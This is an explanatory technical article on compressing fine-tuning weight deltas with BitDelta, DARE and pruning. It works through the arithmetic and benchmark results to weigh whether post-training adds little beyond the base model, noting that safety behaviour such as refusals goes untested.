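# Compressibility of fine-tuning weight changes as evidence about how much post-training adds

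## Weight deltas and the argument from their compressibility

A large language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It does this using its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. Training adjusts these numbers. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, then turn it into an assistant with a shorter round of training called fine-tuning. The weight delta is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights.

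Several groups have found that they can discard most of the detail in a weight delta and the model still scores about as well on standard tests. Some of them take this as evidence that fine-tuning adds little, and that the assistant's abilities were already there before fine-tuning. If they are right, the same may be true of the safety behaviors developers want from fine-tuning, such as refusing dangerous requests.

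### From base model to assistant

Pre-training is the long first phase, and it produces the base model. A base model continues text and has no habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Both models had the fact, but only Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, gave it in a usable form, stopping after Bush's name and his dates in office.

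Post-training covers all training after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example answers and train the model to reproduce them token by token. In preference tuning, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, which are scored by people, a reward model (a second model that imitates human ratings) or an automatic checker. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The methods overlap, since developers often use RL for preference tuning. Lambert associates SFT with format and basic instruction-following, preference tuning with style, and RL on automatically checkable tasks with further gains in performance.

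*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers published every training stage and dataset. It reports about 47 days of pre-training for the version with 32 billion weights, and about 9 days of post-training, which consisted of SFT, then a preference method, then RL. The developers later continued the RL for another 21 days, though on 224 chips, whereas pre-training had mostly used 1,024. Late in pre-training, they also deliberately mixed in instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. So when someone finds latent assistant-like behaviour in a recent base model, its developers may have put it there on purpose.

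### The weight delta, rank and rounding

For each weight matrix the delta is a subtraction, which Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, write as

$$\Delta = W_{\text{fine}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Adding Δ to the base weights gives back the fine-tuned model. Adding a compressed version of Δ gives an approximation, and researchers can test how good it is. Much of this work began as a way to save storage. *D-QRELO* (2026), which presents a recent compression method, notes that K fine-tuned models stored whole take K times the space of one model, while one base model and K compressed deltas take 1 + ρK times that space. Here ρ is the compression ratio, the size of the compressed delta divided by the size of the full one. With one bit for each 16-bit weight, ρ is 1/16, so a base model and twenty compressed deltas fit into the space of 2.25 full models.

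One family of methods lowers the rank of the delta. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns one needs to build its rows. Take this small example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows on the left are not multiples of each other, so the matrix has rank 2. Each matrix on the right has rank 1, because one row and a multiplier for each row describe it completely. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-1 pieces like these and orders them by size. The sizes, called singular values, are 3 and 1 here. Dropping the smaller piece keeps 90% of the sum of the squared entries. This saves little storage for a two-by-two matrix, but a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries, and a rank-1 piece of it needs only 8,192 numbers.

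Rounding can also hide weight changes, because many models store their weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Gao and Gao (2026) calculate in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* that the numbers bf16 can represent near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than about |w|/256. A weight of 0.02 has to change by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes, and a single RL step usually changes it by far less. Training systems therefore keep a more precise copy of the weights in which small changes can build up. Comparing the stored bf16 weights can show no difference even where training changed the more precise copy.

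### The argument in three steps

The inference from compressibility runs as follows.

1. Researchers can compress Δ heavily with little loss in the model's performance.
2. What compresses heavily holds little information.
3. So fine-tuning added little, and most of the assistant's behaviour was already in the base model.

Liu and colleagues reason that because pre-training takes far more computation than fine-tuning, it is "intuitive to assume" that fine-tuning "adds less new information" and that its weight delta should compress well. They then compressed the delta to about one bit per weight, which they say points to a "potential redundancy" in what fine-tuning adds. They are right to be cautious, because a delta might compress for reasons other than fine-tuning adding less information.

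In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced DARE, a method that randomly deletes most of a delta and scales up the rest. They conclude that SFT unlocks abilities the base model already has and does not introduce new ones. Part of their evidence is that models often survive losing 90% of the delta, but deleting even a tenth of the complete fine-tuned weights breaks them. This shows that the assistant depends on its base weights, but not that the delta added nothing new, since a new skill built on the base model would also fail if the base were damaged.

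Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *LIMA* without compressing anything. According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training. Alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people, meaning which of the many kinds of text it can already produce suits a conversation. They use "alignment" broadly, for training a model to serve users' tasks and preferences and not just to be safe. They reasoned that if the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and had people compare its answers with those of other models on 300 test prompts. The raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a same-sized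 model trained on 52,000 examples.

This is good evidence that a base model needs few examples to start answering well, but weaker evidence about safety. The training set contained 13 examples of how to handle a toxic or malicious request. The model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects more generally that such studies show that simple methods can align a model to a certain degree, but leave open how much of alignment is superficial. Lambert adds that many early papers seemed to approximate preference tuning with a little SFT, while later work has repeatedly found that developers cannot easily drop preference tuning.

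The second step of the argument is sound. If a delta of n bits still produces the behaviour, then n bits were enough to specify it, given the base model. But a heavily compressed delta can still be large, because the original is huge. At one bit per weight, the delta for a model with 7 billion weights is still nearly a gigabyte. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), which restates the hypothesis in terms of the length of computer programs, makes this point about BitDelta. The paper's largest fine-tuning dataset comes to about 30 million bits, while its smallest model has about 3 billion weights. Anyone who has the base model and the data can rerun the training, so the size of the data already puts an upper limit on the added information that is a hundred times lower than one bit per weight. Fine-tuning may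 well add little information, but sign-only compression is a poor way to measure the amount.

### What "small" can mean

Getting from the second step to the third is harder because "small" has several meanings. A small change can be a short distance in weight space, one that takes few bits to describe, or a slight change in behaviour, and none of these guarantees the others.

Distance is how far the weights have moved. Yu and colleagues found that SFT usually moves a weight by less than 0.002, but even a tiny move can change performance a lot. Gao and Gao trained a model on puzzles about working out who is lying, and a single training step at a learning rate of one millionth raised its accuracy on 64 of them from 17% to 84%. The step probably brought out something the model could nearly do already, since one step can hardly have taught it logic. That would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis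 quite well. Still, no one would have predicted the jump from the distance alone.

The number of bits is the length of the shortest description of the change, and it doesn't determine how much the change affects behaviour. "Reverse the sign of every weight" is a very short description, but it moves the weights a long way and ruins the model. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) give a less artificial example in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*. They used two methods to compress a LoRA adapter, a set of small low-rank matrices that developers train in place of the full weights, to about one bit per number. The first method came slightly closer to the original numbers, with a relative error of 0.54 against 0.56, but it kept 3% of what fine-tuning had gained, while the second kept 86%. The first method had deleted rows that contributed little to the numerical error but a great deal to the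 behaviour.

David and colleagues also found that the bit count depends on the base model. With the same mathematics data, keeping 90% of the gain took 1.03 bits per number on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.41 on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. It therefore makes little sense to ask how much information a fine-tuning dataset holds without specifying the model trained on it.

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour only slightly. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the idea that SFT mainly brings out existing abilities a dominant view, and cites comparisons in which SFT shifted mostly stylistic tokens. But a count of shifted tokens treats them all alike. Suppose someone asks a model how to make a poison. The base model's most likely response starts with "Sure" and the assistant's with "Sorry", and the rest of each response follows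 from that first word. Recording which of the two a model does takes only one bit, but that difference would matter more to a safety team than any number of changes in tone.

### Recovered gain

Even the first step, that compression costs little performance, needs a careful measure. A compressed model can do well on a test merely because the base model already did, in which case the score says nothing about the delta. The remedy is to count only the improvement that fine-tuning made:

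$$\text{recovered gain} = \frac{\text{compressed score} - \text{base score}}{\text{fine-tuned score} - \text{base score}}$$

A value of 0 means the compressed model does no better than the base model, and 1 means it matches the fine-tuned model. David and colleagues use the same ratio with prediction error instead of test scores.

In Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 2-7B, the base model scores 13.57 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the chat model scores 22.74, and the chat model with a compressed delta scores 20.24. The compressed model reaches 89% of the chat model's score, but its recovered gain is 6.67 of 9.17 points, or about 73%. On their average over several reasoning and common-sense tests, the base model scores 60.53 and the chat model 59.81. Fine-tuning slightly lowered this average, so deleting the delta altogether would give a higher score than keeping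 it. Liu and colleagues warn about this problem and rely mainly on tests where base models do poorly. Recovered gain swings widely when fine-tuning has changed a score by only a point or two. It also covers only the behaviour that the test measures, so a high recovered gain in mathematics does not show how compression affected refusals.

Some of the evidence on the argument comes from compressing finished deltas by keeping only their signs, dropping entries at random or keeping a few SVD components. Other researchers count the stored weights that training leaves unchanged, which *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports is typically 0.6–18.8% after SFT and 36–92% after RL. Others look for the fewest parameters that will adapt a model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) cites a case in which 200 parameters were enough to reach about 90% of full performance in a model with 335 million.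 Safety behaviour needs to be tested separately, both after compression and after very small updates.

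## Keeping only the sign of each weight change

Fine-tuning moves each weight up or down by its own small amount. BitDelta, the compression method that Liu and colleagues introduced, keeps only the direction of each change and moves all the weights in a matrix by the same amount. On the models they tested, this usually preserved most of what fine-tuning had added.

Two projects came close to the idea in 2023. In *GPT-Zip*, Isik, Kumbong and colleagues rounded weight deltas to two bits per entry and deleted 95% of the entries, reducing storage by a factor of up to 52 overall. On four fine-tuned versions of OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, this did not reduce accuracy on the tasks they chose and sometimes improved it. *ComPEFT* describes a version for adapters that reduces every number to plus, minus or zero and stores one shared 16-bit value with them. Liu and colleagues used a simpler method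 and much larger models.

### Building the one-bit delta

For each weight matrix, BitDelta replaces the delta Δ with

$$\hat{\Delta} = \alpha \cdot \text{Sign}(\Delta)$$

Sign(Δ) is a matrix with +1 wherever fine-tuning raised the weight and −1 everywhere else. The scale α is a single positive number for the whole matrix.

To choose α, Liu and colleagues start with the value that brings Δ̂ as close as possible to Δ. Every entry of Δ̂ has the right sign already, so the squared error depends only on the sizes. With n entries in the matrix, it is

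$$E(\alpha) = \sum_i (|\Delta_i| - \alpha)^2 = \sum_i \Delta_i^2 - 2\alpha \sum_i |\Delta_i| + n\alpha^2$$

This is a parabola in α. Its slope, −2Σ|Δᵢ| + 2nα, is zero when α equals Σ|Δᵢ|/n, the average size of the changes. No other pattern of signs does better, because giving an entry the wrong sign increases its error from (|Δᵢ| − α)² to (|Δᵢ| + α)². *XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) had already proved this result for image-recognition networks. It reduced the complete weights to signs and had to train the networks that way from scratch, whereas BitDelta reduces only the delta and leaves the base weights at full precision.

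A delta with four entries, written in thousandths, shows the arithmetic:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{4+1+2+1}{4} = 2, \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The one-bit version halves the largest change and doubles the two smallest. The errors are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and their squares sum to 6, compared with 10 if α were 1 or 3. The squares of the original entries sum to 22, so the one-bit version loses 6/22, or 27%, of the delta's squared size.

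### How much of the delta survives

The same calculation works for a matrix of any size. At the best α the remaining error is ΣΔᵢ² − nα². One can also measure the loss through cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. For a delta and its one-bit version it comes to

$$\cos(\Delta, \hat{\Delta}) = \frac{\sum_i |\Delta_i|}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}}, \qquad \text{share lost} = 1 - \cos^2$$

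The cosine is 0.85 in the example, and it is higher when fine-tuning spreads its changes more evenly across the weights. If every weight moved by the same amount, keeping only the signs would lose nothing. If only one weight in a large matrix moved, BitDelta would spread that change thinly over the whole matrix and preserve almost none of the original change.

Real deltas fall between these extremes. Du, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Location-Aware Cosine Adaptation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on 52,000 instruction examples and found that the entries of each delta closely followed a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. For a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average size of an entry is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, and the average square is σ². Putting these into the formula gives

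$$\cos(\Delta, \hat{\Delta}) = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80, \qquad \text{share lost} = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 36\%$$

*DRIVE* (Vargaftik, Ben Basat and colleagues, 2021) gets the same 36% when compressing the messages that computers exchange while training a model together. *Generative Decompression* (2026) gives ±σ√(2/π) as the best pair of values for storing a Gaussian number in one bit. BitDelta's scale is therefore already the best available, at least for staying close to the original weights.

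A cosine of 0.80 is very high for a matrix with millions of entries. Two random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices would typically have a cosine of around 0.0002. But the one-bit update moves the weights only 2/π, or 64%, as far along the direction of Δ as the original does. Multiplying α by π/2 would restore the full distance, but it would also raise the squared error from 36% to 57% of the squared size of Δ. Minimising the squared error and applying fine-tuning at full strength therefore require different values of α, and the formula doesn't determine which goal matters more to the model's behaviour.

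### Scale distillation

In a second stage, which they call scale distillation, Liu and colleagues freeze the signs and the base weights and train only the scales. They run the same text through the fine-tuned model and the compressed one, and adjust the scales to reduce the squared difference between the two models' logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. Training uses 800 samples of 128 tokens each from a large collection of ordinary web pages and runs for 200 steps. It takes about ten minutes even for a model with 70 billion weights.

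Distillation can add very little information to the compressed model. BitDelta compresses 224 matrices in Llama 2-7B, and distillation trains one scale for each. At 16 bits each, the scales hold fewer than 3,600 bits, compared with about 6.5 billion sign bits. The fine-tuned model produces more than 3 billion logits on the training text, but distillation can use them only to adjust those 224 scales.

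Distillation can still make a large difference. Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, for a casual slogan of fewer than ten words advertising an energy company. With only the signs and average scales, the model wrote a stiff sentence that ignored the word limit. After distillation, it wrote a catchy slogan that ran slightly over. GPT-4 rated the first answer 4 out of 10 and the second 8.

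Distillation also brings back the fine-tuned model's weaknesses. Fine-tuning lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 37.76 to 32.75 in the Instruct version. The signs alone gave 38.82, and distillation lowered that to 31.54. Zephyr likewise fell from 40.26 to 31.92 with distillation, while the uncompressed model scored 34.34. These drops of seven or eight points, towards the scores of a weaker model, suggest that distillation isn't teaching the model something of general use.

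It is less clear why 224 numbers matter so much. Distillation seems more likely to correct the balance between matrices, strengthening the update in some and weakening it in others, than to raise all the scales to make up for an update that is too weak. In *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried scales above and below the average size of the changes, without any distillation. The true average was close to the best choice on GSM8K and two other tests, and scores fell steeply on either side. This gives some reason to doubt that raising all the scales would help, but the experiment does not directly test whether distillation corrects the balance between matrices.

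### Results on 17 fine-tuned models

Liu and colleagues compressed 17 models with between 7 and 70 billion weights, all built on Llama 2, Mistral or MPT base models. Developers had fine-tuned some with SFT alone, others with reinforcement learning from human ratings, and a few to handle longer texts. In their summary, Liu and colleagues report that, after distillation, the compressed models scored within one or two points of the fine-tuned ones on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

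A difference of one or two points can be a large part of what fine-tuning added, even when it is a small part of the total score. On TruthfulQA, the Llama 2-7B base model scores 38.96 and the chat model 45.32, so fine-tuning added 6.36 points. The signs alone give 41.10, which recovers 2.14 points, or 34% of the gain. Distillation raises the score to 44.95 and the recovered gain to 94%. On GSM8K, the signs alone recover 51% of the gain, and distillation raises this to the 73% calculated earlier.

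The table gives scores for these and four other models, with the recovered gain in brackets.

| Fine-tuned model | Test | Base | Fine-tuned | Signs alone | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B Chat | TruthfulQA | 38.96 | 45.32 | 41.10 (34%) | 44.95 (94%) |
| Llama 2-7B Chat | GSM8K | 13.57 | 22.74 | 18.27 (51%) | 20.24 (73%) |
| Llama 2-13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 36.90 | 43.95 | 41.70 (68%) | 43.47 (93%) |
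| Llama 2-13B Chat | GSM8K | 22.74 | 33.13 | 33.36 (102%) | 31.92 (88%) |
| Llama 2-70B Chat | TruthfulQA | 44.82 | 52.77 | 41.63 (−40%) | 51.37 (82%) |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | TruthfulQA | 42.60 | 55.93 | 51.27 (65%) | 55.23 (95%) |
| OpenChat 3.5 | GSM8K | 37.76 | 68.84 | 57.77 (64%) | 57.70 (64%) |

Without distillation, the results are inconsistent. Keeping only the signs preserved the 13-billion-weight chat model's entire gain in mathematics, but left the 70-billion-weight chat model below its own base model on TruthfulQA. Distillation recovered most of the lost performance, and it consistently improved TruthfulQA scores.

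OpenChat 3.5, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, is the clearest exception to the paper's summary. Fine-tuning had raised its GSM8K score by 31 points, a far larger gain than any other model in the table had, and the compressed model lost 11 of them. Distillation didn't help at all. This result, which appears only in the paper's appendix, is a single case, and another Mistral-based model, Dolphin 2.2.1, kept 91% of a 16.5-point gain. Still, it is a reason not to judge the method by models whose fine-tuning hardly affected mathematics.

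These percentages are imprecise. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 20 has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Llama 2-7B Chat gained only about 9 points in total, so its recovered gain of 73% could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The full results also seem to contain copying errors, because most of the scores for one 13-billion-weight Vicuna model are identical to those of its 7-billion-weight counterpart. Those rows are best ignored.

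On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers in short conversations out of 10, Llama 2-7B Chat scored 6.56. The version that kept only the signs of the weight changes scored 6.31, and the distilled version scored 6.47. The paper gives no base-model scores on this test, so we can't tell how much of the gain from fine-tuning this seemingly small loss represents. Liu and colleagues also compared BitDelta with a low-rank version of the same weight changes at about the same size, and BitDelta did better on most of the tests where fine-tuning had made a clear difference.

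The compressed delta for Llama 2-7B takes 1.24 GB, against 13.48 GB for the full model. For Llama 2-70B, the delta takes 8.95 GB and the full model 137.95 GB. The 7B delta is still about 10¹⁰ bits. About 6.5 billion of those bits are signs, and nearly all the rest belong to the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back again. BitDelta leaves these layers, which hold about 4% of the model's weights, uncompressed at their fine-tuned values, so the update is not purely one-bit.

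### Adding more bits

If one bit per weight loses something, more bits should bring it back. Liu and colleagues tested this by applying BitDelta repeatedly. They treat the compressed model as a new base model, calculate the delta that remains, and reduce that to signs with a scale of its own. In the four-entry example, the first round left errors of 2, 1, 0 and −1, whose average size is 1. BitDelta counts a zero as negative, so the second round gives

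$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared error falls from 6 to 2, which is 9% of the original squared size.

They ran up to eight rounds on Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama 2-7B. On TruthfulQA, the score rose from 49.97 after one round to 50.15 after eight, compared with 50.36 for the fine-tuned model. On GSM8K, it fell from 20.17 to 18.80, compared with 19.03 for the fine-tuned model. Both scores ended up closer to the fine-tuned model's, as one would expect, but the changes are small enough to be noise, and the scores fluctuated between the first and eighth rounds. This model had little left to recover, since the first round had already kept 97% of the gain on TruthfulQA.

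Tang and colleagues added detail differently and got clearer results. They grouped the changes by size and gave each group its own average. On Llama 3 and Mistral chat models, scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose with the number of groups, and with sixteen groups the compressed models outscored the originals. So the sizes of the changes are useful, but a rough record of them is enough.

### What one bit per weight can establish

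BitDelta shows that a model can keep most of its fine-tuned behaviour on these tests without the exact size of each weight change. Tang and colleagues kept the signs but drew the sizes at random around the right average, and their models scored about as well as models using BitDelta's single scale. In a separate experiment, they reversed the direction of a random share of the changes and enlarged the rest to compensate, and the models often scored close to their original results. Apparently, no particular weight has to change by a particular amount, or even in a particular direction, as long as the overall update is about right.

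Concluding that fine-tuning added little is a much bigger step, because the signs all come from the fine-tuned model and can't be derived from the base model alone. They might encode new knowledge or instructions for using old knowledge, and the test scores would look the same either way.

The number of signs sets only a loose upper limit on the information that fine-tuning added. In one of the paper's experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16 for Llama 2-7B on a set of conversations, then applied BitDelta to the resulting weight change. BitDelta recovered 97% of the gain on TruthfulQA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the signs take 16.8 million bits, eight times as many as the adapter, which takes about 2.1 million.

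All 17 models date from 2023, and their fine-tuning was light by later standards. On five heavily trained models, however, BitDelta lost more than half of the gain on average, according to *D-QRELO*. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov, 2025) reports that one-bit deltas lowered average scores by at most 0.3 points for chat and reasoning versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Phi-4. This seems to conflict with *D-QRELO*, but the tests were common-sense and basic science questions, which base models tend to answer well already, and the paper gives no base scores, so the recovered gain is unknown.

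The eight tests that Liu and colleagues used are also narrow. They cover mathematics, common sense, reasoning, misconceptions, word prediction and conversation, but none measures whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Liu and colleagues warn that "crucial alignment information may be lost" in compression and call for better ways to detect such losses.

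## Dropping most weight changes at random and rescaling the rest

DARE keeps full information about a few randomly chosen weight changes, whereas BitDelta keeps a little information about all of them. Yu and colleagues introduced DARE mainly for merging several fine-tuned models into one, which is easier when the models' weight changes seldom overlap.

### The method and its average effect

DARE stands for "drop and rescale", and its only setting is the drop rate p. Each entry of Δ becomes zero with probability p. Otherwise DARE multiplies it by 1/(1−p). The method needs no training and no data. At p = 0.5, the small delta from the BitDelta example might become

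$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

At p = 0.9 the surviving entries grow tenfold, and at p = 0.99 a hundredfold.

This multiplier preserves the output of each layer on average. A layer's i-th output is a weighted sum of its inputs $x_j$, and the delta contributes $\sum_j \Delta_{ij} x_j$ to it. Under DARE the expected value of each entry is

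$$E[\hat{\Delta}_{ij}] = (1-p) \cdot \frac{\Delta_{ij}}{1-p} + p \cdot 0 = \Delta_{ij}$$

so the expected output is the same as before. Yu and colleagues' proof ends here. Tang and colleagues argue along similar lines that the expected change in the model's loss is close to zero. But these are averages over many random deletions, and anyone who uses DARE deletes entries once and keeps the result. It also matters how far a single deletion strays from the average.

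### The noise

Write b for a random number that is 1 if an entry survives and 0 if it doesn't. Its variance is p(1−p). Dividing b by 1−p divides the variance by (1−p)², which leaves p/(1−p). DARE decides on each entry independently, so the variances add up, and the variance of the i-th output is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{p}{1-p} \sum_j (\Delta_{ij} x_j)^2$$

The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. *DARE the Extreme* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same factor and also proves that, at high drop rates, the error stays within about 2.7 standard deviations in at least 95% of deletions.

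Whether this noise is harmful depends on the size of the signal, which is the sum $\sum_j \Delta_{ij} x_j$. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, if every term in the sum has the same size c and the same sign, the signal is 4,096c. At p = 0.9 the standard deviation of the noise is √(9 × 4,096) × c, or 192c, which is about 5% of the signal. At p = 0.99 it is 637c, or about 16%.

Now suppose the signs of the terms are random. Most of the terms cancel out, so the signal is typically only √4,096 × c, or 64c. The noise is still 192c at p = 0.9, because the noise formula squares each term, which removes the signs. The noise is therefore three times the signal at p = 0.9 and about ten times the signal at p = 0.99.

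DARE therefore works well when many weights push towards the same result, so that any tenth of them, rescaled, approximates their combined effect. Similarly, a poll can predict an election from a small sample because so many people vote the same way, though the votes outside the sample still matter. If a model still performs well after DARE, this shows that fine-tuning spread its effect redundantly over many weights, not that the effect was small or unimportant.

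The calculation covers one output of one layer. Noise in different outputs is independent, so later layers may average some of it away, and a model may tolerate more noise than this example suggests. That extra tolerance would also come from averaging over many weights.

Distance in weight space does not predict that DARE should work. At p = 0.9, DARE's expected squared error is nine times the squared size of Δ, compared with about 0.36 times for BitDelta with a Gaussian delta. Deleting the delta completely would give an error equal to its squared size, so by this measure DARE is far worse than no fine-tuning.

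The storage it needs is not especially small either. A random seed can regenerate the pattern of deletions, so one only needs to store the seed and the surviving values. At 16 bits each, the surviving values take 1.6 bits per original weight at p = 0.9, more than BitDelta uses. At p = 0.99 they take 0.16 bits per original weight, which is still about 11 billion bits for a model with 70 billion weights.

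### Results at high drop rates

Yu and colleagues tested three families of fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion weights: WizardLM for following instructions, WizardMath for mathematics and WizardCoder-Python for programming. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller language models. Deleting up to 90% of the delta generally had little effect on scores on GSM8K or HumanEval, a set of programming problems. With 99% deleted, WizardMath-70B still did well, but the 7B and 13B versions failed.

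The noise formula explains part of this pattern. When all the terms have the same sign, the noise shrinks relative to the signal as the number of inputs grows. But the main layers of Llama 2-70B have only twice as many inputs as those of the 7B model (8,192 instead of 4,096). That would reduce the noise at p = 0.99 from 16% to 11% of the signal, which hardly seems enough to separate success from failure. Larger models may also spread their changes more redundantly.

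The one notable exception was WizardLM-70B, whose AlpacaEval score dropped sharply at p = 0.9. AlpacaEval uses another model to judge answers to open-ended requests. Yu and colleagues suggest that following instructions takes more general abilities, which depend on more of the delta. In *ImPart*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness when they used DARE to delete about 97% of several deltas. Their AlpacaEval scores measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

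| Fine-tuned model | Test | Base | Fine-tuned | After DARE | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-13B | GSM8K | 17.80 | 63.96 | 58.91 | 89% |
| WizardCoder-13B | HumanEval | 32.32 | 59.76 | 54.27 | 80% |
| Llama 2-13B Chat | IFEval | 19.04 | 33.64 | 24.77 | 39% |
| Llama 2-13B Chat | AlpacaEval | 0.71 | 18.39 | 2.27 | 9% |
| Llama 2-7B Chat | IFEval | 20.52 | 31.79 | 16.82 | −33% |
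| Llama 2-7B Chat | AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 15.63 | 0.36 | 2% |
| Llama 3-8B Instruct | IFEval | 11.46 | 48.80 | 30.50 | 51% |
| Llama 3-8B Instruct | AlpacaEval | 0.08 | 32.13 | 17.76 | 55% |

The mathematics and programming models kept most of what fine-tuning had added, while the Llama 2 chat models lost nearly all of their gain on AlpacaEval. This fits poorly with the superficial alignment hypothesis. If learning to converse were mostly a matter of picking a format, it should have survived at least as well as mathematics. However, Yang and colleagues report that the damaged models repeated themselves, and noise has more chances to disrupt a long answer than a short calculation. The drop on AlpacaEval may reflect that fragility rather than how much the models learned.

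Heavily trained models do even worse. In *D-QRELO*, a baseline that keeps a random eighth of the delta lost 86% of performance on average across five recent models. A model fine-tuned on a large mathematics dataset fell from 88.93 to 9.70 on GSM8K, close to its base model's 5.45. The baseline may not have rescaled the surviving entries, in which case some of the loss comes from omitting that step.

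### Dropping without rescaling, and keeping the largest changes

Without rescaling, deleting 90% of the entries leaves the update at a tenth of its strength. Yu and colleagues found noticeably worse results after deleting only 30% or 40% this way. They also compared the outputs of each layer in WizardMath-7B before and after deleting 90% of the entries. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 with rescaling but fell to about 0.68 without it. The deleted entries mattered as a group, since the remaining ones have to be made ten times larger to make up for them.

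Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) offer a newer explanation of why DARE works in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*. They start from the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with each other. By their count, only a small share of a delta builds the new skill. Most of it cancels interference on the training examples or drifts in directions that the training doesn't constrain, and they argue that DARE removes much of this excess. But random deletion removes useful and useless entries at the same rate. If a skill depended on very few entries, DARE would usually delete most of them and the skill would fail. Chen and colleagues also conclude that pruning can't separate the changes that build the skill from the excess.

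Magnitude pruning, which keeps the largest changes instead of a random selection, did worse than DARE in most of Yu and colleagues' tests, especially at high drop rates. Deng and colleagues found the same on GSM8K after deleting 95% of the weight changes. The score of MetaMath-7B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, fell from 65.50 to 58.22 with DARE and to 22.82 with magnitude pruning.

Magnitude pruning leaves the update too weak, but rescaling the remaining changes makes performance much worse. When Yu and colleagues deleted the smallest 70% of the changes in their 7B models and rescaled the rest, the GSM8K score fell from 46.70 to 0.37, AlpacaEval from 43.85 to 10.61, and HumanEval from 21.34 to 3.05.

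They say only that rescaling large entries has unpredictable effects, but a short calculation suggests a reason. In a Gaussian delta, the largest 30% of entries hold about 78% of the total squared size, so keeping only these entries moves the weights about 78% as far along Δ as fine-tuning did. Multiplying them by 1/(1−p), here 1/0.3, raises this to about 260%, far past the fine-tuned weights, because that multiplier is correct only when the kept entries are a random sample.

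Reinforcement learning may produce a different kind of delta. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already an assistant, on a text game about household tasks. Its success rate rose from 17.7% to 78.3%. They then kept only part of the weight change and set the rest to zero, apparently without rescaling:

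| Entries kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random 10% | 37.9% |
| Random 50% | 76.7% |
| Largest 2% | 75.0% |
| Smallest 50% | 24.0% |

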